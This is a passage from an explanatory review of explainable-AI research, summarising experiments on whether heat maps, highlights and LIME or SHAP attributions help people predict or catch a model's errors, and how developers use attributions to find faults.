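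Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had mislabelled. One group of people drew around the regions that mattered for the true label, and another group did so for a wrong label. Separate groups guessed which of the two labels the AI had chosen, some with a heat map and some without. People without heat maps guessed that the AI had chosen the true label 73% of the time, which fits the idea that they assumed it would see what they saw. Heat maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right.

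The theory's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual guesses. That figure makes the theory look better than it is, because the theory uses people's guesses about the same photographs without a map as their starting beliefs. Comparing the maps still improved the predictions, and the full theory predicted guesses significantly better than starting beliefs alone (p = 0.006). It also did better than a version that measured similarity by adding up differences between pixels, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.02).

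Yang and colleagues think the theory could extend to tables and text but have not tested it there. It would fit the trial run in which people used their own beliefs about crime rates instead of reading the LIME or SHAP chart. It probably fits the CoAX participants less well, because few people have a view on how sulphates affect a wine's quality. Those participants had no explanation of their own to compare, so they relied on earlier cases.

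Explanations that match people's expectations may have a drawback. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked people to judge answers to questions about short passages. Some saw words that other people had highlighted to justify the answer, and others saw highlights from one of two attribution methods. The researchers told everyone that the answers and highlights came from an AI. Half of the answers were wrong, and their highlights supported the wrong answer.

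People rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than the machine ones, but they didn't judge the answers any better with them. They were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients, 73% with the other attribution method, and 79% with no highlights. None of these differences was significant. Integrated gradients had the highest accuracy but the lowest helpfulness ratings, and Pafla and colleagues speculate that its odd-looking highlights made people check the answers more carefully.

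Across all the kinds of explanation, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (r = −0.38). This is partly a result of the study's design, because the AI was right only half the time and anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, people who trusted it more would probably have scored better. Still, people missed many of the AI's mistakes, rejecting only 52% of its wrong answers while accepting 95% of its right ones.

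Pafla and colleagues suggest a cause they call explanation confirmation bias. People approve of an explanation when it highlights what they would have highlighted, whether or not the answer is right. This resembles the persuasive explanations that other researchers have fitted to the answer a person expects, but nobody designed these highlights to persuade. The experiment didn't test this idea directly, and there may be a simpler cause. People rated highlights of just the answer in the passage about as well as the human highlights, so they may prefer compact highlights to ones scattered over a paragraph.

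### Explanations for finding faults

Developers might object that most of these experiments test the wrong people on the wrong task. They might say that attributions are tools for finding faults in a model, so it is no surprise that the public can't use them to predict its decisions. LIME, for example, exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Pafla and colleagues advise against even calling highlights explanations, but they accept that highlights can reveal a model's biases to practitioners.

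Yang and colleagues' theory suggests why this works. A developer already knows roughly what a good explanation would look like, and "Posting" looks nothing like it. The developer can see that something is wrong without predicting the classifier's next answer or combining any scores. Heat maps also helped in the photograph experiment when the AI had made a mistake, which fits the review of 68 heat-map studies.

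Jalali and colleagues provide some evidence from tabular data, with participants closer to the intended users. They asked people to predict the model's answer for two homes that it had put in the wrong price class. At first, participants saw explanations of one home from each of the three classes. They predicted the model's answer correctly in 42% of attempts with LIME and 34% with SHAP, while guessing would give 33%. The researchers then added explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, all close to a border between classes, and accuracy rose to 65% with LIME and 52% with SHAP.

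Those additions gave people something to compare the test homes with, while the attribution method stayed the same. But both rounds used the same two homes and the same questions, and no group repeated the task without the extra examples, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Jalali and colleagues recommend showing mistakes and near misses alongside every explanation. A developer who has labelled data can do this easily, but a loan applicant usually can't see the mistakes the lender's model has made.

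Professional training doesn't guarantee good use of attributions either. Yang and colleagues cite research in which practitioners read too much into explanations or used them too little. Faults are easiest to spot when the feature is absurd. In the lender example, where an applicant's score dropped after a pay rise, the bar for income would look sensible, and a developer would have to compare two applications that differ only in income to notice the problem.
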